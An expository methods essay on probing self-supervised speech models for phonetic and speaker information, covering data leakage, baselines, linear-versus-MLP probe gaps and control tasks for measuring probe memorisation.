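Speech activations contain a lot of information about the speaker. In *Probing phoneme, language and speaker information in unsupervised speech representations*, de Seyssel, Lavechin and colleagues (2022) averaged CPC activations over each phone and trained linear probes on them. For a model trained on English, the probe for the speaker's gender was wrong 5.8% of the time. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reports that linear models can decode both the speaker and the phone from the same hidden states. If a speaker appears in both the training and test data, a probe can learn the features of that person's phones and score higher than it would on a new speaker. The standard TIMIT split prevents this by putting each speaker in either the training or the test data. It usually omits the two sentences that all 630 speakers read, which would otherwise appear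 in both.

A random split of frames is even worse, because it can put nearly identical frames from the same phone in both the training and test sets. If a phone has three frames and each has an 80% chance of going into the training set, a test frame from that phone has at least one of the other two in training 96% of the time (1 − 0.2²). A probe can then score well by memorising the training frames. A large MLP can memorise more than a linear probe, so this leak can also create a false gap between their scores. Splitting by speaker prevents both problems because it keeps all frames of a phone together. In cross-validation, all of a speaker's frames should be in the same fold.

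Even with a proper train-test split, a probe's score only measures how well it does on the kind of speech in the test set. Martin and colleagues used recordings of a single speaker, so their probes were never tested on another voice.

### Accuracy, macro-F1 and relative error reduction

A poor probe can look good when some phones are more common than others. In this invented example, a probe classifies 1,000 test frames of three fricatives. The F1 for a phone is twice the number of its frames that the probe labels correctly, divided by the sum of the number of frames of that phone and the number the probe labels as that phone.

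| Phone | Actual frames | Predicted frames | Correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [s] | 800 | 860 | 780 | 0.94 |
| [z] | 150 | 130 | 90 | 0.64 |
| [ʒ] | 50 | 10 | 10 | 0.33 |

The accuracy is 88%, which sounds high, but always guessing [s] would give 80%. Relative error reduction measures how much of the remaining error the probe removes:

(accuracy − majority accuracy) / (1 − majority accuracy)

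Here the probe's accuracy gain over the baseline, as a share of the largest possible gain, is (0.88 − 0.80) / 0.20, or 40%. Macro-F1, the plain average of the three F1 scores, is 0.64, compared with 0.30 for always guessing [s]. If the probe learned to recognise every [ʒ] and changed nothing else, accuracy would rise only from 88% to 92%, but macro-F1 would rise from 0.64 to 0.88.

The majority guess matters less with a full set of phones. In *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, the most common phoneme accounts for 11.6% of frames, and a linear probe on HuBERT's last layer is 87% accurate, reducing the majority guess's error by 85%. Broad phone classes are more uneven in frequency. For the eight classes used by de Seyssel and colleagues, random labelling is right 24% of the time, about twice the 12.5% expected if the classes were equally common.

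Tanibata and colleagues report macro-F1 and weight the training loss so that rare phones count as much as common ones. This weighting suits macro-F1, but it makes the probe overestimate the probability of rare phones. The probe's cross-entropy on ordinary test data then gives a looser estimate of information than necessary, so a study that reports information in bits should train without these weights.

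### Acoustic features and untrained models

Beating a majority guess shows only that the probe has learned something. To find out what the speech model contributed, researchers train the same probe on MFCCs or a spectrogram, which shows how well it does without the model, and on activations from a copy of the model with random weights. This copy has the same layers and the same number of dimensions, so any advantage of the trained model over it comes from training.

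Each baseline needs the same labels, split and type of probe as the main result. A linear probe on MFCCs is not a valid baseline for an MLP probe on HuBERT, because an MLP might also score higher than a linear probe on MFCCs.

A probe can score higher on longer vectors even when they contain no extra information. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, probed the language model ELMo for grammatical relations. They doubled the length of its input vectors by joining each vector to a copy of itself. With up to about 2,000 training examples, the doubled vectors outperformed ELMo's best layer, which the original vectors never did. With all the data, doubling made almost no difference (72.9% against 72.7%), and the best layer reached 85.7%. When labelled speech is scarce, the difference in length could similarly distort a comparison between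 80 spectrogram values and 768 HuBERT coordinates.

### A probe that barely registered training

Chrupała and colleagues tested how much the untrained baseline matters. They used three models, each in a trained and a randomly initialised version:

| Model | Layers after the convolutions | Training task |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer-ASR | 12 Transformer layers | Transcribing audiobooks |
| RNN-VGS | 4 recurrent layers | Matching spoken captions to images |
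| RNN-ASR | 4 recurrent layers | Transcribing the same kind of captions |

The local probe was a linear classifier that predicted the phoneme at a single time step from the activations there. The global probe pooled the activations of a whole utterance, using either a plain average or learned weights, and predicted which phonemes occurred anywhere in it. Both probes were scored by relative error reduction. Another method used no classifier and checked whether stretches of speech with similar phonemes had similar activations.

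For the Transformer, both probes clearly separated the trained model from the untrained one. For RNN-VGS, the local probe scored nearly the same on both versions at every layer, while the global probe separated them from the first recurrent layer onward. RNN-ASR showed the same overall pattern. Chrupała and colleagues write that with the local probe alone, they would have concluded that training only weakly affects how recurrent models encode phonology. The similarity method also separated trained from untrained models when applied to whole utterances, but its correlations for single frames were low for both.

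They also checked whether RNN-VGS's activations merely reflected the images, since captions of similar images share words and therefore phonemes. The similarity of the activations still helped predict the similarity of phoneme strings after they accounted for the images.

Chrupała and colleagues recommend always reporting an untrained baseline and using global methods alongside local ones. The first recommendation is well supported. The case for global probes is less clear, because they measure something different from local probes and the wide gap they show between trained and untrained networks is partly mechanical. In an untrained recurrent network, activations averaged over an utterance end up close to zero, which Chrupała and colleagues say makes them uninformative. But a linear probe can in principle scale up small numbers, so rescaling the averages before training the probe would show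 how much of the gap remains.

### Why random networks help a linear probe

A linear probe on an untrained layer is in effect an MLP whose first layer has random weights. In the earlier square, the red corners are at (0,0) and (1,1) and the blue ones are at (0,1) and (1,0). Suppose an untrained network keeps x and y and adds one unit with arbitrary weights, r = ReLU(0.7x + 0.4y − 0.3). The score r − 0.55x − 0.25y is then 0 at both red corners and −0.15 at both blue ones, so a linear probe can separate the colours. Almost any random unit that is zero at some corners and positive at others would also work. An untrained layer with hundreds of units has many such units, and the probe only has to find a useful weighted sum of their outputs.

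Chrupała and colleagues found that their local scores rose with depth in untrained recurrent networks. They attribute this to the recurrent layers mixing in earlier frames, since a plosive is easier to identify from several frames than from one.

The scores for their untrained Transformer stayed flat, and they suggest this is because random attention blends all time steps and leaves activations close to random. But Meng and colleagues found that each vector in an untrained Transformer still depended mostly on the audio at its own position, so the flat scores may instead mean that random attention adds little useful context. In either case, an untrained Transformer is a weaker baseline than an untrained recurrent network. Tanibata and colleagues found that the best layers of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 had a macro-F1 of only about 0.18 after 100 training updates, and 0.76 and 0.83 at the end of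 training. Martin and colleagues nevertheless found that an untrained HuBERT scored above chance on their contrasts.

### Information about neighbouring sounds

Even when a trained model beats all these baselines, it can be unclear what information the probe uses. Kunz and Kuhlmann gave a small MLP the BERT vector of one word and trained it to name a nearby word from a vocabulary of 8,282. At the best layers, it named the next word 62% of the time and the previous word 51%. At the input layer, where BERT has not yet mixed in information from other words, its accuracy was at most 12% for any neighbour.

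A probe for grammar could work out its answers from information about the neighbouring words, even if BERT doesn't represent grammar as such. Kunz and Kuhlmann call this the context-only hypothesis and argue that no common baseline rules it out. A randomly initialised encoder also mixes in neighbouring words, but a probe may do better on the trained model only because that model stores them more accurately.

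Choi and colleagues found that a speech model's activations at the centre frame of a phone also encode features of the phones immediately before and after it, especially in later layers. Those neighbours limit what the phone can be. For example, an English word that starts with [s] and a plosive can continue with [l] or [r] but not with [n]. A probe could identify a phone by combining such patterns with rough information about the sound itself.

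The warning applies less directly to phones than to grammar, because a frame usually contains the sound that the probe has to predict. Context can also be real phonetic evidence, as when the end of a vowel indicates which plosive follows. A high score still shows that the probe can identify the phone from the activation, but not that the model has a category for that phone independent of its surroundings.

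An advantage over MFCCs is especially ambiguous because an MFCC frame covers only about 25 milliseconds, while a HuBERT vector draws on a second or more. Giving the acoustic probe three extra frames on each side, about one phone in each direction, makes the comparison fairer. Researchers can also test a probe on three-phone sequences absent from its training data. If accuracy drops much more on these than on equally rare phones in familiar sequences, the probe was relying on neighbouring phones.

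## Training both probes and interpreting the gap between them

The probe gap is the MLP probe's score minus the linear probe's score on the same activations and test data. For phonemes, the gap was 5.2 points in the final layer of S-JEPA and 1.7 points in the final layer of HuBERT. A gap may mean that a layer contains phonetic information in a form that flat boundaries can't separate, but it can also result from how the researchers trained the probes. To interpret the gap, they need to make the hidden layer the only important difference between the probes.

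### Training the two probes alike

The first step is to run the speech model once, store its activations, and give both probes the same frames with the same scaling. The usual scaling subtracts each coordinate's mean over the training frames and divides by its standard deviation. Without it, coordinates with large values dominate early training, and a penalty on large weights affects some coordinates much more than others.

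In *Cognitive Coding of Speech*, Lotfidereshgi and Gournay (2021) found that a linear probe on their model's context vectors classified 52% of frames correctly, and a probe with one hidden layer reached 64.1%. But the second probe also received vectors from earlier in the network, so it is unclear how much of the 12-point difference came from the hidden layer. They also rebuilt CPC and tested it with the phone labels and data split that van den Oord and colleagues had published. A linear probe on their version scored 51.9%, compared with 64.6% in the original study. Subtracting a published linear score from one's own MLP score is therefore unreliable, because a difference this large between two versions of the same model would exceed most gaps between probes.

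Researchers should tune each probe separately on validation speakers who appear in neither the training nor the test data. For the linear probe, the main setting is the strength of the weight penalty. The MLP has several more, including the number of hidden units, the learning rate, the stopping point and the amount of dropout (randomly switching off units during training). Researchers should use the test speakers only after fixing all these settings.

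Tanibata and colleagues trained an MLP probe, stopping after three passes through the data without improvement on a held-out tenth of the training set. For the linear probe, they removed the hidden layer and kept the rest of the procedure. Averaged over HuBERT's top three layers at the end of pretraining, macro-F1 was 0.72 with the linear probe and 0.74 with the MLP. The probes differ only in the hidden layer, but a learning rate that suits an MLP may be too low or too high for a linear probe, so several rates are worth trying for each.

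The MLP also needs several random seeds. Rahul and colleagues reuse a single seed for all 49 sets of activations they probe, which is reasonable for linear probes because their training is convex. An MLP can reach a different solution with each seed, and a seed that works well at one layer may work badly at another. Five seeds give a rough idea of the variation, and the researcher can report the average and spread of the gap across them.

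The gap also depends on which speakers are in the test set, and retraining the probes with different random seeds doesn't measure that uncertainty. To estimate it, researchers can resample the test speakers with replacement a thousand times and recompute the gap on their frames each time. The middle 95% of the results gives an approximate 95% confidence interval. This interval is often narrower than the one for either probe's score, because an unclear speaker usually lowers both scores.

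A five-point gap means less when the linear probe's accuracy is 60% than when it is 90%, because the MLP removes an eighth of the linear probe's errors in the first case and half in the second. By this measure, the MLP removed 30% of the linear probe's errors on S-JEPA, 11% on HuBERT and 10% on WavLM. Subtracting the MLP's cross-entropy from the linear probe's gives the gap in bits, an estimate of how much more information the MLP can use.

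### Early results and the spectrogram baseline

Two older studies are useful mainly when read together. Van den Oord and colleagues trained and probed CPC on 100 hours of LibriSpeech, a corpus of audiobooks, with phone labels from forced alignment. A year later, in *An Unsupervised Autoregressive Model for Speech Representation Learning*, Chung, Hsu and colleagues (2019) trained their own versions of CPC on 360 hours of the same corpus and tested them on recordings of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*. They also introduced autoregressive predictive coding (APC), which trains a recurrent network to predict a spectrogram frame a few steps ahead. They report error rates, which the table converts to accuracy.

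| Study | Input to the probe | Probe | % of frames correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| van den Oord and colleagues | Untrained CPC network | Linear | 27.6 |
| | MFCCs | Linear | 39.7 |
| | CPC | Linear | 64.6 |
| | CPC | One hidden layer | 72.5 |
| Chung and colleagues | Spectrogram | Linear | 50.0 |
| | Spectrogram | One hidden layer | 56.6 |
| | Spectrogram | Three hidden layers | 58.7 |
| | Best CPC version | Linear | 57.9 |
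| | Best APC version | Linear | 66.5 |

Van den Oord and colleagues took the improvement from the hidden layer as a sign that a linear probe can't recover everything CPC encodes. But they report no hidden-layer score for MFCCs or for the untrained network, so the 7.9-point gap could also reflect a gain that a hidden layer would give with almost any representation of speech.

The spectrogram results make this more plausible. A hidden layer of 512 units added 6.6 points there, without any speech model. With three hidden layers, the probe beat a linear probe on the best CPC features by 0.8 points, even though it used single spectrogram frames while CPC summarises the preceding audio. That lead is small, and Chung and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between runs. Even so, an MLP probe can do as much for phone recognition as that version of CPC did.

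These figures are now out of date. Linear probes on newer models such as HuBERT classify well over 80% of frames correctly, which leaves less room for a gap. The choice of classifier still affects comparisons between models, though. In *Speech Self-Supervised Representation Benchmarking*, Zaiem, Kemiche and colleagues (2023) replaced the classifiers on nine frozen speech models with different ones, many of them much larger than a probe, and the rankings changed on most tasks.

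### Speaker information that a linear probe missed

The most instructive gap in this literature concerns speaker information. In *Analyzing Speaker Information in Self-Supervised Models to Improve Zero-Resource Speech Processing*, van Niekerk, Nortje and colleagues (2021) wanted to remove speaker information from CPC activations before sorting them into phone-like clusters. They reasoned that the speaker stays the same throughout an utterance while the phones keep changing, so the average of an utterance's vectors should mostly describe the speaker. They confirmed this by using these averages alone to identify the correct speaker, out of 40, for 95.8% of utterances.

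They therefore standardised each utterance, subtracting its average vector and scaling every coordinate to the same variance. Then they trained probes on single frames to predict the phone (out of 41), the speaker and the speaker's gender. The MLP had one hidden layer of 1,024 units. The test set contained ten new utterances from each speaker.

| Activations | Probe | Phone, % | Speaker, % | Gender, % |
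|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Linear | 75.7 | 93.4 | 96.7 |
| Standardised | Linear | 77.0 | 14.8 | 55.3 |
| Original | MLP | 80.1 | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| Standardised | MLP | 79.7 | 89.0 | 98.1 |

Chance accuracy is 2.5% for speaker and 50% for gender. From the linear probe alone, van Niekerk and colleagues could reasonably have concluded that standardising had removed nearly all speaker information, but the MLP still identified the speaker from a single frame 89% of the time. The gap between the two probes grew from 6.1 to 74.2 points for speaker and from 3.1 to 42.8 points for gender. The speaker and gender results are not independent, because the training and test utterances came from the same 40 people and an MLP that recognises a person can also learn that person's gender.

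A theorem in *LEACE* (2023) explains why the linear probe failed. If every class has the same average activation, no linear probe can achieve a lower average cross-entropy than the best probe that ignores the activation. Cross-entropy is convex in the probe's scores, so replacing each frame's scores with the average scores for its class can't raise the average loss. Because the probe is linear, the average scores for a class are the scores at that class's average activation. If all classes share that activation, they also share those scores, so a probe that outputs the same scores for every frame does at least as well.

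Standardising each utterance sets its average to zero, and therefore the average of every speaker. The linearly usable information about the speaker, measured by cross-entropy, is then zero, however much speaker information remains. The linear probe's accuracy can still be somewhat above chance because the theorem applies to the loss, not to accuracy. The averages are also exactly equal only over complete utterances, so leaving out silent frames, for example, would shift them slightly.

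The square from the voicing-and-place example shows how the speaker can remain identifiable after standardising. Suppose half of speaker A's frames are at (1, 1) and half at (−1, −1), while speaker B's are split evenly between the other two corners. Both speakers have an average of zero and a variance of one in each coordinate, so standardising changes nothing. The product of the coordinates still identifies the speaker, and only the MLP can compute it. Something similar happens in real speech if two people's vowels differ from their own averages in different ways. An MLP can identify the vowel and then identify the speaker from their version of it.

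Van Niekerk and colleagues note that speaker information remains in a nonlinear form, but they write in their abstract that standardising "effectively removes speaker information". Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023) repeat that description in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces* and propose another method, which deletes the directions along which the speakers' average vectors differ. On the same CPC model, this raised the linear probe's speaker error from 0.45% to 82.3%, while phone error barely changed. They conclude that the method removes nearly all speaker information. But deleting all those directions makes the speakers' averages equal, so by the theorem a linear probe should fail whether or not other speaker information remains. They didn't train an MLP, which could have detected any remaining speaker information.

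Hiding the speaker's identity from linear methods can still be useful. Van Niekerk and colleagues found that clusters of standardised vectors distinguished phones better across speakers, reducing the error on a standard discrimination test from 8.3% to 6.6%. Standardising the vectors would not be enough to protect privacy, since anyone with an MLP could recover the speaker's identity.

For phones, by contrast, standardising raised the linear probe's score by 1.3 points and lowered the MLP's by 0.4, reducing the gap from 4.4 points to 2.7. A likely reason is that the same phone occupies somewhat different positions for different voices. The MLP can adjust for the voice by itself, but the linear probe does better when standardising removes the difference first. If so, part of the original gap came from the way CPC combines phone and speaker information.

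### When the MLP does no better

*Heard but Not Heeded* (September 2026) found little or no advantage for an MLP probe over a linear one. Its labels are seven speaking styles, such as happy, sad and whispering, so it is not evidence about phones. The MLP scored higher than the linear probe at only four of the 19 layers, and by at most 0.4 points. At the layer where the MLP trailed most, its accuracy was 61.9%, compared with 66.0% for the linear probe.

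An MLP large enough to copy any linear probe can still do worse than one on test data. Training may stop before the loss is low, or the MLP may fit peculiarities of the training speakers that a linear probe can't represent.

The second problem is a risk in *Heard but Not Heeded*, which uses recordings of four people. Each probe was trained on three of them and tested on the fourth. The MLP used early stopping from the software library scikit-learn, which by default sets aside a random tenth of the training examples and stops when accuracy on them no longer improves. Those examples come from the same three people, so accuracy on them doesn't show whether the MLP has begun to fit their voices. Setting them aside also leaves the MLP with less training data. The paper describes giving rare styles extra weight for the linear probe but not for the MLP, so the hidden layer may not be the only difference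 between the probes.

The form of the input can also affect the gap. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) tests whether CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, represents spatial relations. Its baseline uses vectors that record only which words a caption contains. On these vectors, the linear probe scored 0.359 on the paper's scale and the MLP only 0.218. Most entries in such vectors are zero, so each of the MLP's many first-layer weights gets relatively few useful examples. Speech activations are rarely that sparse, but the result shows that the larger probe's score is not always an upper limit.

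There is a simple way to prevent most negative gaps. The researcher adds a direct linear path to the MLP, so that its scores before the softmax are

Wh + b + W₂ ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

and starts with W and b from the trained linear probe and W₂ at zero. At first, this probe gives exactly the same answers as the linear one. Training then changes all the weights, and the researcher keeps the version with the best validation score, counting the starting point as one of the candidates. If the hidden layer doesn't help, the result is the linear probe itself. A small negative gap on the test speakers is still possible, because the validation speakers are different people.

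### Finding the cause of a gap

A positive gap has four common causes, which a researcher can test for in the order of the table. The first two concern how the probes were trained, so there is no point in interpreting the gap before testing for them. The researcher should rule out leaks between the training and test data before running any of these tests.

| Cause | Test | Result that indicates it |
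|---|---|---|
| Poor optimisation | Retrain both probes with other learning rates and more steps | The gap changes by more than it varies between seeds |
| Too little data | Train on a quarter, half and all of the training speakers | The gap is still changing when all speakers are included |
| The probe works out the phone from acoustics | Add an acoustic MLP's phone scores to the activation and retrain the linear probe | The linear probe recovers most of the gap |
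| A nonlinear code in the model | Same test | Most of the gap remains |

An undertrained linear probe makes the gap too large, and an undertrained MLP makes it too small. Training loss helps to identify which probe is undertrained. If the MLP's loss on the training frames is higher than the linear probe's, with dropout switched off and only a weak regularisation penalty, the MLP hasn't trained properly. A well-trained linear probe should reach almost the same loss with a second optimisation method.

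A probe trained on too little data has a low loss on the training frames and a much higher loss on new speakers. This usually hurts the MLP more, which makes the gap look smaller. But a linear probe with 768 inputs and no weight penalty can also overfit a few minutes of speech, while an MLP with dropout and early stopping may not. The resulting gap shrinks with more data. Any added training data should come from new speakers, because extra frames from speakers already in the training set contribute little. If the linear probe's score has levelled off and the MLP's is still rising as data is added, the true gap is probably larger than the measured one.

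The remaining two causes are harder to separate, because in both the activation contains phonetic information that the linear probe can't decode. They differ in how much the speech model has computed. The layer may preserve much of the spectrogram, and an MLP can classify phones from that, as it did for Chung and colleagues. Or the model may have computed information about phones that is hard to extract from the spectrogram frame, and stored it nonlinearly.

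A first check is to run both probes on a spectrogram and on an untrained copy of the model. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* shows why such baselines matter. The MLP scored up to 0.214 on spatial relations in CLIP's early layers and 0.086 at the last layer. The same MLP scored 0.218 on the list of words alone, so it may have gained no more from the early layers than it could work out from the words. Without that baseline, the early-layer scores might look like evidence of a nonlinear code that the model later loses.

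In the test in the table, the researcher trains an MLP on a spectrogram, including a few neighbouring frames, and uses it to score every phone for every frame. With 38 phones, appending these scores to a 768-dimensional activation gives the linear probe 806 inputs. Suppose that on the activation alone, the linear probe scores 80% and an MLP probe scores 85%. If the linear probe reaches 84% with the added scores, nonlinear processing of the acoustics can explain most of the gap. If it reaches only 80.5%, the MLP probe is probably using something else in the activation. The acoustic MLP should be trained on different speakers from the final linear probe, because its scores on its own training frames would be unrealistically good.

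This test shows whether the gap requires anything beyond what a probe could compute without the model. It can't prove that the original MLP used acoustics, because the layer may have discarded the acoustic details and encoded the same distinctions in another way.

If most of the gap remains, the next step is to find out why the boundaries between phones are nonlinear. One way is to train separate linear probes for different groups of speakers, or for phones after vowels and phones after consonants. If these probes match the MLP, the direction that distinguishes two phones probably depends on the speaker or the preceding sound. Another way is to standardise each utterance, which removed more than a third of the phone gap in CPC. Any gap that remains after these tests may come from memorisation, which control tasks with random labels help to measure.

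S-JEPA's 5.2-point gap has not been tested in these ways. Ioannides and colleagues used the same fixed settings for all three speech models, and the gaps for HuBERT and WavLM were below two points, so a flaw that affected every model equally can't explain the difference. They split about five hours of speech at random and don't mention separating speakers across the splits, so the MLP may have learned individual voices. But linear probes on utterance averages identified the speaker 99.7% of the time for S-JEPA and 99.1% for HuBERT, so speaker information alone doesn't explain why only S-JEPA has a large gap.

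Acoustic detail is a more likely explanation for the gap. S-JEPA has six Transformer layers and the other two models have twelve, so its final layer may retain more unprocessed acoustic detail for an MLP to use. Two tests would help determine whether S-JEPA has a nonlinear code for phones or the probe does more of the recognition itself. The first is to run both probes on a spectrogram. The second is to repeat the S-JEPA comparison with the acoustic scores added and new speakers in the test set.

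## Choosing how complex the probe may be

If an MLP still beats a linear probe after the tests for optimisation, data and acoustics, it may have memorised more. Test recordings contain many of the same words as training recordings. A large probe can learn to recognise the word *speak* from a single activation and output its phones, even if the activation doesn't represent those phones in any general way. Stanford NLP's *Designing and Interpreting Probes* compares this to training a network to classify a camera's pictures, which doesn't show that the camera has learned to classify them.

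A smaller probe memorises less but may miss real phonetic information. To choose a size, researchers need a measure of how much a probe can memorise.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed such a measure for text models. Their real task was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe reads the vector of one word and chooses among 45 tags, such as singular noun or adverb. The control task keeps the vectors and the set of tags but assigns the tags by lottery:

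1. List every distinct word in the corpus.
2. Draw one tag at random for each word, giving common tags a higher chance.
3. Label every occurrence of the word with that tag, in both the training and the test sentences.
4. Train a new probe on these labels, with the same design and settings as the real one, and score it on the test sentences.

If *dog* draws "adverb", the correct answer for *dog* is "adverb" in every sentence. No language model could have learned this table in advance. The probe has to recognise the word from its vector and remember the tag. For words that never occur in the training sentences it can only guess, so even a perfect memoriser scores below 100%. The difference between the two scores is the selectivity:

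selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang probed the first recurrent layer of ELMo. Their MLP had one hidden layer, with 1,000 units unless they limited it.

| Probe | Limit | Real tags, % | Random tags, % | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP | None | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear | Dropout of 0.4 | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
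| MLP | Dropout of 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Linear | Rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP | 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

When the probes' complexity was not limited, adding a hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. The small gain on the real tags is therefore poor evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech nonlinearly. The linear probe also memorised a lot, since it got 71.2% of the random tags right.

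Low selectivity means that a probe could have memorised the real tags, not that it did. To look for evidence of whether this happened, Hewitt and Liang compared the errors of ten MLPs and ten linear probes. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as *rental equipment*, but they more often labelled a singular name ending in *-s*, such as *Systems* in a company's name, as a plural name. Hewitt and Liang hypothesise that the MLPs combined separate cues for "plural" and "name" into a category that ELMo may not represent, but they didn't test this further.

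### Limits that worked and limits that didn't

The rank of a linear probe is the number of independent weighted sums it takes from the activation. A rank-10 probe reduces the activation to 10 numbers, then scores every label from those. Its weight matrix is a product W = LR, where R has 10 rows and L has 10 columns. An MLP with 10 hidden units also reduces the activation to 10 numbers, but it applies a ReLU to them before scoring the labels.

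When Hewitt and Liang probed for part-of-speech tags, three limits raised selectivity with little loss of accuracy: a low rank or small hidden layer, a penalty on large weights (weight decay), and fewer training sentences. Each worked only within a certain range, so they had to search for good values. Dropout and early stopping had no consistent effect. On the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, cutting the training data lowered accuracy considerably, and early stopping improved the selectivity of MLPs.

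Dropout fails here because researchers use it to shrink the difference between training and test scores, and memorising words creates little difference. The same words occur in the test sentences, so a memorised table works just as well there. Cutting the training data limits memorisation more directly, because the probe has to see each word at least once to learn its random tag, whereas a general rule can be learned from a few hundred sentences.

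Probes with more than ten hidden units sometimes work better. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) tested more than 10,000 settings on a multilingual version of BERT. With no weight penalty, probes with one hidden layer of 40 to 80 units did better than simpler ones, even on measures that account for memorisation. A small weight penalty helped, while stopping before about 24,000 training updates could hurt.

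Tanibata and colleagues regularised their 256-unit phone probe with dropout, early stopping and a small weight penalty. Dropout and early stopping did little to improve selectivity in probes for part-of-speech tags, so these settings don't guarantee a selective phone probe. Their linear probe, which they call a capacity control, shows that their main result doesn't depend on the probe having a hidden layer. Between two stages of HuBERT's training, macro-F1 in the top three layers rose by 0.16 with the linear probe and by 0.13 with the MLP. However, a linear probe can also memorise, so it can't replace a control task.

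A low rank also makes the comparison between linear and MLP probes fairer. For 38 phones and 768 coordinates, a rank-10 linear probe has 8,098 parameters and a 10-unit MLP has 8,108. The ten extra parameters are the hidden units' biases, so the ReLU is almost the only difference between the two probes.

### Why renaming the phones is no control

The method can't be carried over to speech by shuffling the names of the phones, so that every [p] becomes "m", every [m] becomes "s", and so on, because this doesn't test memorisation. A linear probe has a row of weights for each phone, and moving the row for [p] to the position for "m" gives the right answer under the new names. The same exchange works in the last layer of an MLP. Apart from random variation in training, both probes therefore score the same as before, and selectivity is zero however well the model encodes phones.

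Drawing a name independently for each phone, as Hewitt and Liang did for words, changes little. Some phones then share a name, and 38 draws from 38 names produce only about 24 different ones on average. A linear probe may lose some accuracy if a name covers two very different phones, such as [s] and [m], because one set of weights has to score both highly, but it also has fewer classes to confuse. Either way, the probe still mostly uses the phonetic information that the real task measures.

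Hewitt and Liang's method works for text because words are much finer units than parts of speech. The 45 tags cover thousands of words, so giving each word a random tag produces groups that don't follow the grammar. A control for phones also needs units finer than phones. These units must recur in the test recordings, or memorising their labels can't raise the test score.

### A control that works for phones

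One such unit is a phone together with its two neighbours. The [p] in *speak* belongs to the sequence [s p i] and the [p] in *spell* to [s p ɛ]. For each three-phone sequence in the training transcripts, the researcher randomly draws one of the 38 phone labels, with probability proportional to the label's frequency. Every [p] in [s p i] might then be labelled "m", and every [p] in [s p ɛ] labelled "t". A probe trained on these labels has to identify all three phones and remember the label for the combination.

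The table compares this design with the alternatives, assuming that no speaker appears in both the training and the test data.

| Unit with its own random label | What the probe would memorise | Accuracy on new speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Phone class | Only new names for the phones | About the same as on the real task |
| Single frame or phone in the recording | Each training example separately | Chance |
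| Word | A label for each word, which it must recognise from one phone | Above chance, if it can recognise words |
| Three-phone sequence | A label for each combination of a phone and its neighbours | Above chance, if it can use the combinations |

Control labels must repeat across examples for selectivity to penalize complex probes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a control task as assigning random labels to inputs. If each input gets its own label, no probe can beat chance on new recordings, so selectivity is the real accuracy minus chance. A probe with a million hidden units would then look as selective as a linear probe with the same accuracy.

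Word labels are closest to the original method and suit a researcher who suspects that the probe recognises words. Every phone of *speak* gets the same label, so the probe has to identify the word from any one of its phones. Sequences are usually the better choice for phones because they recur more often than words and match a shortcut that the probe could use. Choi, Yeo and colleagues found that a frame's activation encodes features of the neighbouring phones, so the information needed for that shortcut is available.

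MLPs should also do better than linear probes on the sequence control. Suppose an activation is the sum of three vectors, one each for the previous, current and next phone. A linear probe's score for a label is then a sum of three contributions, which can't fit every assignment of labels to phone combinations. For example, the probe can't give one label to [s p] and [l t] and another to [s t] and [l p]. This has the same structure as the voicing-and-place problem, and an MLP can solve it. Real activations are not exact sums, so a linear probe will also memorise some combinations.

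Three precautions make the control score easier to interpret:

- A probe that reads only the middle phone can still guess the label of its most common sequence. If half of all [ŋ] sounds occur in one sequence, that guess is right for half of them. The researcher should calculate this phone-only baseline from the training labels and report it next to the control score.
- Sequences that occur only once or twice in training tell little about the probe. It is better to use sequences from at least several training speakers, and to score both tasks on the same test phones.
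- One random table may happen to be easy. Drawing about five tables and averaging the scores reduces this risk.

### Limiting what the probe can read

Martin and colleagues used different controls in their study of aspiration, and limited the activation instead of the probe. They reduced each layer's activations to their first d principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. To choose d, they trained linear probes on two distinctions that a phonological representation should contain, consonant against vowel and stressed against unstressed vowel. Two others were ones it should not contain, namely whether the sound four positions earlier or later was a consonant or a vowel. They then picked the d with the highest value of

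S = sum over layers of (P₁ + P₂ − N₁ − N₂)

where P₁ and P₂ are the scores on the wanted distinctions and N₁ and N₂ the scores on the unwanted ones.

For HuBERT, this gave 16 dimensions, so a three-class linear probe on a Transformer layer has 48 weights instead of 2,304. With all dimensions, the probes on trained models had scored close to the maximum on the aspiration contrasts, which could hide differences between models. With the reduced activations, their scores were no longer close to the maximum, and HuBERT trained on speech clearly outperformed versions trained on other sounds or not trained at all.

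A drawback of this method is that principal components keep the directions with the most variation, not those with the most phonetic information. A low score may mean only that a distinction lies outside the main directions. The method also set different limits for different inputs. The version trained on other sounds got 8 dimensions, while the spectrogram baseline kept all 80 because it did poorly on the target distinctions at any size. The scores therefore compare these inputs at different levels of complexity.

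### Whether random labels measure the probe alone

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by running a control task on the language model GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. If the score depended only on the probe, it should have been the same for both.

| Model | Probe | Real tags, % | Random tags, % | Selectivity |
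|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained GPT-2 | Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 |
| Trained GPT-2 | MLP | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 |
| Random GPT-2 | Linear | 38.8 | 35.8 | 3.1 |
| Random GPT-2 | MLP | 47.9 | 45.7 | 2.2 |

The MLP's score on random tags fell by 24 points when its input came from the random model. Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe. Results from their own method support this even more clearly. The method trains vectors that are placed before the sentence so that GPT-2 itself predicts the tag. It learned almost nothing on random GPT-2, but on trained GPT-2 it reached 74.5% on the random tags, more than the MLP did.

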